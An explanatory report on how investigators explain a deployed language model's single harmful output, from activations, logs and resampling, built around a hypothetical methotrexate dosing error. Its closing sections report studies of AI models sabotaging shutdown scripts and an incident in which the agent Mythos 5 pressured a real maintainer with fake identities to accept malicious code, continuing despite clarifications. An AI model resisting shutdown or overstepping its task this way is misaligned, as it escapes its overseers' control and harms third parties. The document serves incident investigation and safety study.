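# Explaining a single output of a deployed language model from its internals when investigating an incident

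## What an investigator wants to know, and what the model's internals might tell

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly computing what should come next. Companies use these models in pharmacy helplines, bank assistants and coding tools, and occasionally one produces an answer that hurts somebody or that nobody can make sense of. Investigators can read the logs and rerun the model under changed conditions, and sometimes they can also examine its internal calculations. An account of why a model produced one particular output is called a per-decision explanation. When it rests on the model's internal workings, it belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes as trying to explain trained neural networks by uncovering their underlying mechanisms. How much such an explanation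 adds to logs and behavioural tests is an open question.

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their prescriptions, using a model rented from an AI developer. A woman with rheumatoid arthritis has lost the leaflet for her methotrexate and asks how to take it. The reply gives the dose as four 2.5 mg tablets daily, where "daily" should have been "weekly". She follows the advice for eight days and is admitted to hospital with a blood disorder.

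Methotrexate is a real drug, and this dosing mistake does happen. Low-dose methotrexate is taken once a week, but few medicines are, so patients and professionals easily mistake it for a daily one, and the overdose can kill. *Trends and variation in unsafe prescribing of methotrexate* describes an NHS inquiry held in 2000 after a patient died this way. *Implementation status of safety measures to prevent errors with non-oncologic methotrexate* (Brühwiler, Gresch and Schwappach, 2023) reports a survey of Swiss pharmacies in which 35% of community pharmacists and 48% of hospital pharmacists had come across a methotrexate error by a physician, pharmacist or nurse.

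If the woman's pharmacist had caught the error in time, people would disagree about whether anything reportable had happened. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare the current definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near harm, while the EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires harm that has occurred. An investigator has reason to prefer the broader definition, because the computation that produced "daily" is the same whether or not anyone took the tablets.

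The invented case is also easier to investigate than real ones tend to be, because the harm comes from a single word. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) describes the case of Bowen Wan, who died after tapering her epilepsy drug with ChatGPT's help, and whose parents are suing OpenAI. She averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. In a second suit, described in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, a former pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism. Neither complaint obviously depends on a single word that an investigator could trace.

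### How a model writes an answer

Software cuts the conversation into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model takes in the whole sequence so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. At some point the sequence ended in "take four 2.5 mg tablets", and after one more pass through the model, the software added "daily". The model computed the scores for the rest of the reply from a sequence that included that word.

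Each pass runs through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token, using the lists it has already computed. In today's standard models, some layers move information between token positions (from "methotrexate" to the end of the sentence, say) and others process the information at a single position. How strongly one activation affects another depends on the weights, billions of values that training adjusts to reduce the model's mistakes and that stay fixed afterward. The weights are the same for every patient who uses the chatbot, but the activations are computed anew in each conversation, so an explanation of a single decision mostly describes the activations.

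The individual numbers in a model's activations mean little on their own. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that a neuron, one of the units that make up a layer, typically serves many unrelated functions, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activations (particular combinations of the numbers) that tend to stand for a recognisable concept. In one of the paper's examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model of the AI company Anthropic, received a prompt that described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, headache and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check. The model answered "visual disturbances". Features for preeclampsia were active although the word was not in the prompt, and when the researchers suppressed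 those features, the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. An investigator of the methotrexate case would hope to find a similar intermediate step, one that was absent from the text but affected the answer. The researchers call the preeclampsia example simple, with textbook symptoms.

Chance comes in when the software picks the token. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

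$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose that at $T = 1$ "weekly" had a probability of 92% and "daily" 8%. About one patient in twelve would then read "daily". At $T = 0.5$ the figure falls below 1%, and at $T = 0$ the software always takes the top-scoring token, so "daily" should never appear. (In practice commercial services can give varying answers even at zero, as the AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, points out.) The spread can be wide. Lindsey and colleagues restarted one answer fifty times from the same point, using a model that researchers had deliberately trained into odd habits. In 42% of the continuations the model brought up calling 9-1-1, and in 56% it urged the user to vote.

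If the model sampled "daily" at a probability of 8%, chance explains why this patient got it and the previous patient did not. The investigator still needs to explain why the probability was 8% when it should have been negligible, which depends on the computation before sampling.

Many current models also write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text that precedes the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by an international panel of experts, gives the example of a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. The reasoning model considers a pencil and a candle before reaching the answer, while a model without the reasoning step answers with a sugar cube. The model produces this text token by token, in the same way as the answer, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that it often misrepresents the internal process. So although it reads like an explanation, an investigator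 has to check it like any other output.

### Four questions inside one "why"

"Why did it write 'daily'?" runs together at least four questions, and a good answer to one can leave the others untouched.

An investigator may want to know what in the input triggered the word. The woman may have written "my daily tablets", or the chatbot's search tool may have pasted in the leaflet for a different drug. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups such causes as contextual factors: the way the user set the task, the tools, and the information that reached the system. Investigators usually test such a cause by changing the suspect passage and running the model again.

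The investigator may instead want to know what computation turned the input into the output. Two explanations fit the input and output in the methotrexate case equally well. The activations may never have represented methotrexate as a weekly drug, or they may have done so but been outweighed by a stronger general tendency to follow "tablets" with "daily". The second explanation is plausible because Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways running in parallel in almost every prompt they investigated, some cooperating and some competing. The difference could matter for the repair. Including the right leaflet in the model's input ought to help if the knowledge was missing, but might help much less if the knowledge was present and outweighed.

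Sometimes a bad output comes from the system that serves the model rather than from the computation the model learned. In August and early September 2025, a misconfiguration of Anthropic's servers corrupted token generation for some requests to its Claude models, and a separate routing error affected 16% of requests to one model at the worst hour, the software news site InfoQ (2025) reported. An investigator who started by examining the model's features would have been studying the wrong part of the system.

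Why training inclined the model to give such an answer is a separate question. Most tablets are taken daily, so the training text may have made that answer more likely. This is a guess, but even developers can often do little better. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o markedly sycophantic. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that the combination of several changes was responsible, though each had seemed beneficial when assessed individually.

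The investigator also wants to know which human decisions let the output reach a patient. People chose the temperature, wrote the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), and decided that no filter was needed between the model and the public. A crude check for "methotrexate" near "daily" would have stopped this reply. The lack of such a check would not be unusual. Of the 68 Swiss community pharmacies that answered Brühwiler and colleagues on the point, 65 had no software alert for a daily methotrexate dose. In a real case from May 2025, the chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said a change to the system prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. A trace of the model's internals would presumably have led back only as far as the wording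 of that prompt. Investigators would need edit histories and interviews to find out who changed the prompt and who let the change through.

A per-decision mechanistic explanation addresses the computation. It also partly addresses the trigger, because an attribution graph, a diagram of what contributed to one output token, traces those contributions back to the tokens of the prompt. It does not cover the training history or the human decisions, although knowing which mechanism failed may narrow the search through the training data. Ezell and colleagues' third group of causes, cognitive errors, covers failures such as misunderstanding a request, which an analyst can often identify from activity logs and the chain of thought. The computation is a level below these failures. The explanation that the model misunderstood her may be correct but still leave open which of the two stories about methotrexate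 is true.

Explaining one output also differs from explaining how a model behaves in general. A complete explanation of why the model wrote "daily" here would not show how often it makes the same mistake with other weekly drugs. Finding that out requires asking it hundreds of such questions. The resulting error rate, say one in two hundred, would still not explain what happened to this patient. Lindsey and colleagues present their traces as proof that a mechanism operates in a given context, but do not guarantee that it operates elsewhere. When they wanted a broader picture of how Claude refuses harmful requests, they computed graphs for 200 varied prompts and looked for the features with the most influence on average.

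### Who can see what

An investigator's access determines which of these questions he or she can pursue. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access.

White-box access means having the model's weights and the records of its training, including the data and settings. The developer usually has this. Grey-box access means having the logs, the prompts in force, the documents the model's search tool draws on and the configuration, but not the weights. A company that deploys somebody else's model normally has this level of access, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider the most common in practice. Black-box access means having only the model's inputs and outputs. Regulators typically start with this, as would the woman with the methotrexate, who has only a copy of her chat.

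Dehghantanha and Homayoun follow one imagined incident from all three positions. A financial firm's chatbot starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer links the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm establishes from its records that a suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator can show that the harmful pattern exists but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or its inputs. These confidence levels are assumed for the thought experiment rather than measured, but the differences between the three positions are plausible. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that, as a result, the party first affected is often the least able to reach the evidence that could best explain the cause.

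They also concede that access is partial in practice. In one common case, the developer has published the model's weights for anyone to download. If the pharmacy chain had used such a model, it could compute the activations itself, and an expert working for the patient could do the same if given the exact version and the full input. Both could then study the computation that produced "daily". Neither would have the training data, so they could not determine why the model had the disposition it did.

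### The case for looking inside, and a doubt

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for this kind of work in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argues that ordinary software does something because a person programmed it to, whereas developers, as his colleague Chris Olah puts it, grow generative models more than they build them. When such a model summarises a document, he says, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another. He attributes many of the risks of AI to this ignorance. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive, and he bet that the field would develop one within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

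Amodei's point about deception matters most for incident work. When investigators suspect a system of concealing something, its outward behaviour is poor evidence, and he compares relying on it to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. Nobody suspects the pharmacy chatbot of concealment, so behavioural tests should be quite informative about it, though they would be less informative about an AI agent that had hidden what it did.

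However, the essay argues for something slightly different from what an investigator needs. Amodei describes searching a model for persistent faults before they do damage, whereas an investigator has to explain a single answer afterward. His evidence comes from that kind of search. In an exercise at Anthropic, one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some of them making productive use of interpretability tools. He acknowledges that a gap remained between theory and practical value, and that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from the work.

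Even a true account of the computation might not answer anybody's question. Lindsey and colleagues report that their tools gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their most consistent finding was that the computation is complex, and apparently only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could faithfully describe even a simple response. Much of such a graph would also be uninteresting. When a model does a sum, for example, many of the active features only register that the text is about numbers or make a number more likely as the next token. A full list of what contributed to "daily" could be correct but useless to the patient, the pharmacy and the court. Somebody has to select what to include, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that the right selection depends on which concepts the reader already has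 and what they want to do with the explanation.

Part of the difficulty yields to a sharper question. An investigator does not really need to know why the model wrote "daily" out of all possible tokens. The useful question is why "daily" scored as high as it did against "weekly". If contribution $i$ adds $a_i$ to the score of "daily" and $b_i$ to the score of "weekly", the gap between the two scores is

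$$z_{\text{daily}} - z_{\text{weekly}} = \sum_i (a_i - b_i)$$

and whatever pushes both words equally drops out of the sum. The features for "this is about tablets" and "a frequency comes next" largely cancel. With luck a few big terms remain, such as a leaflet for the wrong drug. Nothing guarantees the luck. The gap may consist of thousands of small differences with no large one among them, and then a pharmacy chain that has to decide whether to keep its chatbot would learn more by asking it about methotrexate a thousand times and counting.

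## Preserving the evidence and reproducing the output

Investigators need the exact input that the model received, and the same model to run it on, both to trace the computation behind "daily" and to ask the chatbot about methotrexate a thousand times. At least eight days pass between the chatbot's reply and the patient's admission to hospital. In that time, the pharmacy chain may update its leaflets, and the developer may replace the model.

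### What to save

The patient's copy of the chat contains only part of the input. Before each reply, the chatbot's software assembles a longer text. This text typically starts with the system prompt, which often includes the day's date, and also contains the passages that the search tool retrieved, the results of any other tools, and markers between speakers. When a conversation grows long, the software may replace the older messages with a summary. Any chain of thought that the developer hides from users was also part of the text from which the model computed "daily". An investigator who leaves any of this out will be studying the model's response to a different input.

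The safest record is the token sequence, because software can split the same text into tokens in several ways. The investigator also needs the exact model version (a product name is not enough), the sampling settings and the serving configuration. The sampling settings include the temperature, any rule that excludes unlikely tokens, and the seed, a number from which the software generates its random choices. The serving configuration is the type and number of chips, the version of the serving software and the precision of the arithmetic.

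Some of this evidence disappears much sooner than the rest. Investigators of ordinary computers follow an "order of volatility", collecting the shortest-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a nine-layer equivalent for AI systems in their process model of August 2026. The right-hand column below applies it to the pharmacy's chatbot.

| Order | Evidence | In the methotrexate case |
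|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the AI chips, including activations | The same request or the next one overwrites it |
| 2 | The assembled input | Vanishes with the request unless somebody logged it |
| 3 | Network and tool traffic in transit | Vanishes unless somebody was already capturing it |
| 4 | Working memory of the host computers | Recoverable in principle, though tools for reading it are immature |
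| 5 | Serving logs | Usually recoverable, if they exist |
| 6 | The document store behind the search tool | The chain's leaflets, which change whenever staff update them |
| 7 | Saved records of an agent's actions and memory | Probably few, since this chatbot mostly answers questions |
| 8 | Weights | Stable, but only the developer has them |
| 9 | Training data and history | The most stable layer, again only with the developer |

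Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to start with the most volatile evidence available, even if more durable evidence would prove more. They consider recovering the first, most volatile layer largely aspirational, because it usually requires instruments installed before the incident. However, an investigator who has the tokens and the weights can recompute the activations, so in practice the assembled input is the most urgent thing to preserve.

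How investigators can preserve evidence depends on their access to the system. A developer can compute hashes (short codes that would change if anyone altered a single byte) of the weights and datasets, sign the hashes, and record where each file came from. A company that deploys the model can export its logs and take dated snapshots of its prompts, configuration and document store. An outsider can save little more than transcripts, timestamps and whatever version name the service displays, and should ask the developer early for disclosure. All of them should keep a chain of custody, a record of who handled the evidence and how.

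A hash and a custody record can show that a copy has not changed since it was made, but not that it matches the system as it was on the day of the reply. If the pharmacy chain copies its leaflet store on the ninth day, the copy will contain that day's leaflets, which may differ from those used for the reply. Logging the retrieved passages with each reply would avoid this problem.

There is no equally simple remedy for the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that a provider may update or retire a model without notice before the investigation starts, and that an outsider usually cannot verify that the model under examination is the one that did the harm. The missing tool, which they call model version attestation, would be a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieved material and serving conditions that produced it. In their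 imagined case of the financial chatbot, the regulator has only transcripts and reported version names when it learns that the model has changed. They acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their workflow on a body of real investigations.

### Recomputing the activations

The model wrote the reply one token at a time, but now that all the tokens are known, an investigator can feed in the whole sequence and compute the activations at every position in a single pass. Given the weights, the activations at a position depend only on the tokens up to that point. The only random step was the software's choice of tokens, and the record already contains the tokens it chose.

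Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) use this property in *DiFR* to check whether companies run the models they advertise. They note that processing known text often has three to five times the throughput of generating it.

Storing the activations would be extravagant by comparison. Take a conversation of 100,000 tokens and a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer for each token, which is the shape of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. At two bytes per number, the activations come to

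$$100{,}000 \times 80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 131 \text{ GB}$$

and this counts only one list per layer, although a model computes several other intermediate results. The tokens themselves, at four bytes each, take 0.4 MB. The weights of such a model take about 140 GB, roughly as much as the activations of this one conversation, but a single copy of the weights serves for every conversation the model ever had.

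The recomputed numbers will rarely match the originals to the last digit, because computers round their sums and may do the additions in a different order. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Detent* that when training software recomputes a model's own outputs, the numbers match the originals bit for bit on only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens. The discrepancies are usually small, though. When Karvonen and colleagues ran models on various chips and configurations, recomputing the scores with the same seed gave the same token more than 98% of the time. Rounding differences this small should not affect an explanation that depends on strongly active features, but they might affect one that depends on a barely active feature or on two words with almost equal scores.

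Outputs from mixture-of-experts models are harder to reproduce. These models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, and which ones a token uses can depend on the other customers' requests that the server is handling at the time. With one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues found that moving from the serving program vLLM to Hugging Face's library produced discrepancies about as large as those from deliberately storing some intermediate results at lower precision. Many interpretability tools are built on that library, so an investigator should first recompute the output on the original software and chips, then check that the research version gives similar scores before tracing anything with it.

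### Why rerunning the prompt may give a different answer

Regenerating the reply is harder than recomputing its activations because the software has to pick every token again. If "daily" had a probability of 8%, a rerun will most likely produce "weekly", and there is a 43% chance ($0.92^{10}$) that "daily" won't appear in any of ten reruns. A pharmacy that reruns the prompt a few times and sees the correct dose has learned very little about whether the patient misread her answer. Counting how often an output recurs over many reruns, known as resampling, is more informative.

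The text can vary even at temperature zero, for reasons Thinking Machines explained in September 2025. The underlying cause is rounding. On a computer, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away when it is added to the much larger number, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. The order of addition can therefore change the result, and a model does an enormous number of additions.

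A language model's scores for the same request can shift slightly depending on how busy the server is. The server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Thinking Machines found that a common explanation for the variation, the unpredictable order in which a chip's many processors finish, does not affect the computation a language model normally performs when it writes. If a server receives exactly the same set of requests again, it returns exactly the same results.

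To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then replaced the routines that do the arithmetic with batch-invariant ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two deterministic versions.

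With a transcript, an investigator can recompute the activations without regenerating the text, so rounding differences cannot change the tokens. When the software regenerates a text, a small rounding difference can change one token, which alters the input to every later step and can lead to a different answer, as the Feynman example shows.

Later work has made exact regeneration much faster. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a scheme that lets the server generate tokens quickly, then verifies them and rolls back any that fail. *Vosti* (2026) presents a serving engine mathematically verified, under stated assumptions, to give each request the same result regardless of batching. Xin and colleagues keep the fast arithmetic routines but prevent batch size from affecting which routine the software chooses. On the two models they tested most thoroughly, this took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as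 ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. They also found that, under ordinary serving, a change in server load alone altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 grade-school maths problems.

Their system can replay even randomly sampled text bit for bit if the seed was recorded. Speed is therefore now a weaker reason to run a medical chatbot whose answers nobody can reproduce. But replay requires the same chips, software build and settings, so the operator has to choose such a system before an incident and record its configuration.

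### Checking the model and the draw

A recorded seed has another use. Most modern serving programs pick a token by adding random noise to every score and taking the highest total:

$$t = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + T g_i)$$

Here $z_i$ and $T$ are the score and the temperature, as before, and $g_i$ is noise that the software generates from the seed. At $T = 1$, probabilities of 92% for "weekly" and 8% for "daily" mean that their scores differed by $\ln(0.92/0.08) \approx 2.44$. "Daily" would be chosen only if its noise exceeded that of "weekly" by more than 2.44. An investigator with the seed can regenerate the noise and check whether it did. If so, "daily" was sampled by chance. If "weekly" should have been chosen by a clear margin, the investigator should suspect the serving software, as in Anthropic's 2025 fault. Rounding is unlikely to make the two cases hard to tell apart, since even a shift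 of 0.1 in the score difference would change the word in fewer than one draw in a hundred.

This applies the token check developed by Karvonen and colleagues, who use it on many tokens at once because a single token seldom carries enough information to identify a misconfigured system. They needed up to 300 output tokens to reliably detect that a model's weights had been compressed to four bits, and thousands to detect some subtler changes. A short answer about tablets may contain too few tokens. But a persistent fault would affect other replies from the same server, so investigators could pool several days of replies.

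A small record of the activations, saved when the model writes the reply, would be stronger evidence that the model produced the text. *TOPLOC* (2025) tests fingerprints made of the 128 largest values in the last layer, saved every 32 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues instead shrink the activations with a random projection, which roughly preserves how far apart two sets of activations are. Two output tokens were then enough to detect the four-bit compression. In one of their harder tests, where the output was generated and checked on different chips, they needed 7.25 bytes per token, or about 0.7 MB for the conversation of 100,000 tokens.

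Such fingerprints could supply part of the version attestation that Dehghantanha and Homayoun find missing, but the patient would still need someone with the weights to do the comparison. The fingerprints also cannot show that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could invent a reply, run it through the genuine model and save a valid fingerprint.

Cryptographic proofs can let an outsider check a computation without seeing the weights, but they are slow to produce. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a recorded run on Llama-2-70B took 5.4 hours of preparation and then about 13.9 hours per inference, mostly to compute the answer in the integer arithmetic that the proof method uses. Checking the proof took 46 seconds. A court might wait 14 hours for evidence about one disputed answer, but doing this for every reply would be impractical for any company.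 The proof would also help only if the integer version behaved like the model that the patient used.

### What defeats preservation

Since the text takes so little space, the main obstacles to keeping it are contracts, privacy and the way companies run their services.

Some developers offer zero-retention contracts, under which they do not keep a customer's prompts and replies after processing them. A pharmacy chain has good reason to want one because its patients ask about their illnesses. After an incident, only the developer has the weights, and it needs the chain's logs for the text. The two can still recompute the activations together if the chain saved everything it sent and received. Hidden reasoning, or instructions that the developer added on its own servers, may be permanently lost.

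The chain may also delete its copy for privacy, either because a patient asks it to or because it routinely erases health data after a few weeks. Keeping every conversation in case one matters later would put many patients' privacy at risk for the sake of a few investigations. A reasonable compromise might be to delete records on a short schedule but preserve the relevant ones as soon as somebody reports harm, although this fails if the report comes after they have been deleted.

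Retiring a model withdraws it from service but does not necessarily delete it. Customers and regulators can no longer query it, but the developer's own staff can still recompute the activations if the developer has kept the weights and a working copy of the old serving software. If the chain had used an open-weight model and kept its own copy, the developer's decision to retire the model would not affect the chain's access to it.

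Even when the evidence seems complete, routing can lead an investigator to examine the wrong model. Some services divide requests made under one product name among several models, for instance according to difficulty or load, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun list hidden routing among the things that make behaviour hard to reproduce. If the log records only the name that the customer requested, the investigator may load the wrong weights and explain in detail a computation that never took place. The recomputed scores can help reveal this mistake, because if the supposed model gives very low probabilities to many of the words in the reply, another model may well have written it.

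### Log-keeping duties in the EU

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. It lists the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification. For other high-risk systems, it does not expressly require logs to include the full assembled input or the seed.

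*Article 19*, reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, sets the same minimum for companies that deploy these systems. Other laws, particularly data-protection law, may create exceptions to both requirements.

These three articles do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The pharmacy's chatbot may not be high-risk, though it might be if the law counted it as a medical device.

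*Article 73*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a provider to report a serious incident, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it or within 10 if somebody has died, and then to investigate it. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule could matter a good deal, because a company would naturally respond to the methotrexate reply by rewriting the system prompt that afternoon. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the date of application, but the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk mostly don't apply until December 2027, so the reporting duty probably covers few systems before then.

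The July regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order companies to keep data and documents that the office needs to assess compliance. This power mainly covers systems whose developer also built the underlying model, which seems to include ChatGPT but not a pharmacy chatbot on a rented model. For the chatbot, a national authority or a court would have to issue any such order, and it would protect only the records that the pharmacy chain and the developer still had.

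## Testing causes by editing and re-running the transcript

With a saved transcript and a model that still runs, an investigator can learn a lot about what caused an output without examining activations. The easiest method is to read the chain of thought, if there is one. The investigator can also interrupt the model with a question, for instance by stopping the pharmacy chatbot just before "daily" and asking how often patients take methotrexate. Resampling takes more work but usually reveals more. The investigator edits the transcript, runs the model many times from the edited point, and checks whether the output changes. An explanation drawn from the internals is worth producing only if it improves on what the investigator can learn from these methods.

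### How to run the test

Suppose the chatbot's search tool returned the leaflet for another drug, one that patients take every day, and the investigator suspects that the wrong leaflet caused the error. The test has five steps.

1. Choose where to restart. The best point here is the beginning of the reply, so that the model composes the whole answer again.
2. State the hypothesis and its prediction. If the leaflet caused the error, "daily" should become much rarer when the model receives the right leaflet.
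3. Edit that one thing, and leave the patient's message and the system prompt alone.
4. Run both the edited and the unedited transcript many times, at the original temperature.
5. Compare how often "daily" appears.

The unedited runs are essential as a comparison. Ten edited runs that all give "weekly" prove little by themselves, because ten unedited runs could easily do the same. A neutral edit is a useful second control, since almost any change to the text changes some outputs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that added a sentence to an agent's unfinished reasoning and then forced the agent to choose an action. Even a neutral sentence changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cases.

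The number of runs depends on how rare the output is. If an action has a 5% chance of occurring in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is $1 - 0.95^n$. This reaches 95% when

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

so the investigator needs 59 runs. For an action with a chance of one in a thousand, the figure is 2,995. The same arithmetic limits what a clean result can show. After 59 runs without the action, the true rate could still be almost 5%, which would be alarming in a chatbot that answers thousands of patients.

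Comparing two rates takes more runs than seeing an action once. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, an investigator needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

runs of each version. If the right leaflet cuts "daily" from 8% to 1%, about 130 runs of each are enough. If it only halves the rate, the figure is about 550. An investigator who can see the model's scores can avoid some of this counting, because the scores give the probability of a single word directly. They don't give the probability of a decision that an agent reaches over hundreds of steps.

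### What "why" means for a rare output

Resampling can show what raised the probability of "daily" to 8%, which is enough to repair the chatbot. But the patient may want to know whether the right leaflet would have prevented what happened to her.

The random noise that most serving programs use to pick tokens makes this question answerable. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes how to work backward from a recorded text to noise that could have produced it, and then reuse the noise with an altered model. The same idea works for an altered prompt. Suppose that only "weekly" and "daily" were in contention and that the right leaflet would have lowered "daily" from 8% to 2%. The noise for "daily" then had to exceed that for "weekly" by more than $\ln(0.98/0.02) \approx 3.89$, instead of the 2.44 that was enough with the wrong leaflet. Of the draws that pass the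 first threshold, the share that also pass the second is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.08} = 25\%$$

so the right leaflet would have prevented this particular error with a probability of 75%. If somebody recorded the seed, the investigator can regenerate the noise and replace the 75% with a yes or a no. The answer means less for a long text, because after the first changed word the remaining noise applies to a different sentence.

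### Apparent resistance to shutdown

A few changes to a prompt can sometimes overturn the obvious explanation for a model's behaviour. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, had reported that models working through maths problems sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down. This looked like a drive to survive. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined the behaviour in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The team specialises in model internals, but here it read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and changed the instructions.

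The model had to keep requesting problems and submit its answers at the end, but on the third request it learned that the next one would shut the machine down. It complied, by making that next request immediately, in only 7% of 1,000 episodes. The team counted anything else as non-compliance, even an attempt to submit the answers early. When the first message included a warning of a possible shutdown and an instruction to allow it, compliance rose to 84%. In the remaining episodes, the model had written that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. The team guessed that the model could not tell which instruction took priority, so they added a statement that the shutdown instruction did, and compliance rose to 100%. It stayed at 100% when the team told the model that it would be wiped and replaced, and when the shutdown order came only after the model had submitted its answers.

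A commenter on the post objected that an explicit order may outweigh a tendency to avoid shutdown without removing it. The experiment with the late shutdown order does not settle this, because a model that resists only to finish its task would also comply once the task was done. A team member replied that this narrow kind of resistance explains everything they saw, so the case is no longer evidence for a general drive to survive. That seems right, and the study claims no more than that. The commenter and the team largely agree about what the model did but disagree about how worrying it is.

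Ambiguous instructions may not explain shutdown resistance in other models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade's later paper, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several sometimes subverted the shutdown, and the models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter prompts mostly reduced resistance, but Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%. An investigator would have to repeat the test on Grok 4 before blaming ambiguous instructions for its resistance.

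### The Mythos 5 investigation

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, faced a harder case in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test with live internet access, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. At that stage, the institute could not be certain when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. The model had called the people it targeted "personas" and had written that they were simulated. If it attacked because it believed this, correcting the belief should have stopped it.

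Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. When an agent works for a long time, software periodically replaces its history with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the code. They added up to 16 clarifications, most of which indicated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. Another was that the attack would not get the agent to its goal. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied the responses to its commands, based on the original transcript where possible. They ran 25 samples at each of nine levels, from 0 to 16 clarifications.

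Adding clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers about the attack but did not make it attack less often. With all 16 clarifications, it continued in every sample, which supports a true rate of roughly 89% or more. In separate branches, the researchers asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise. With only about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25 samples (12%), though with so few samples the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

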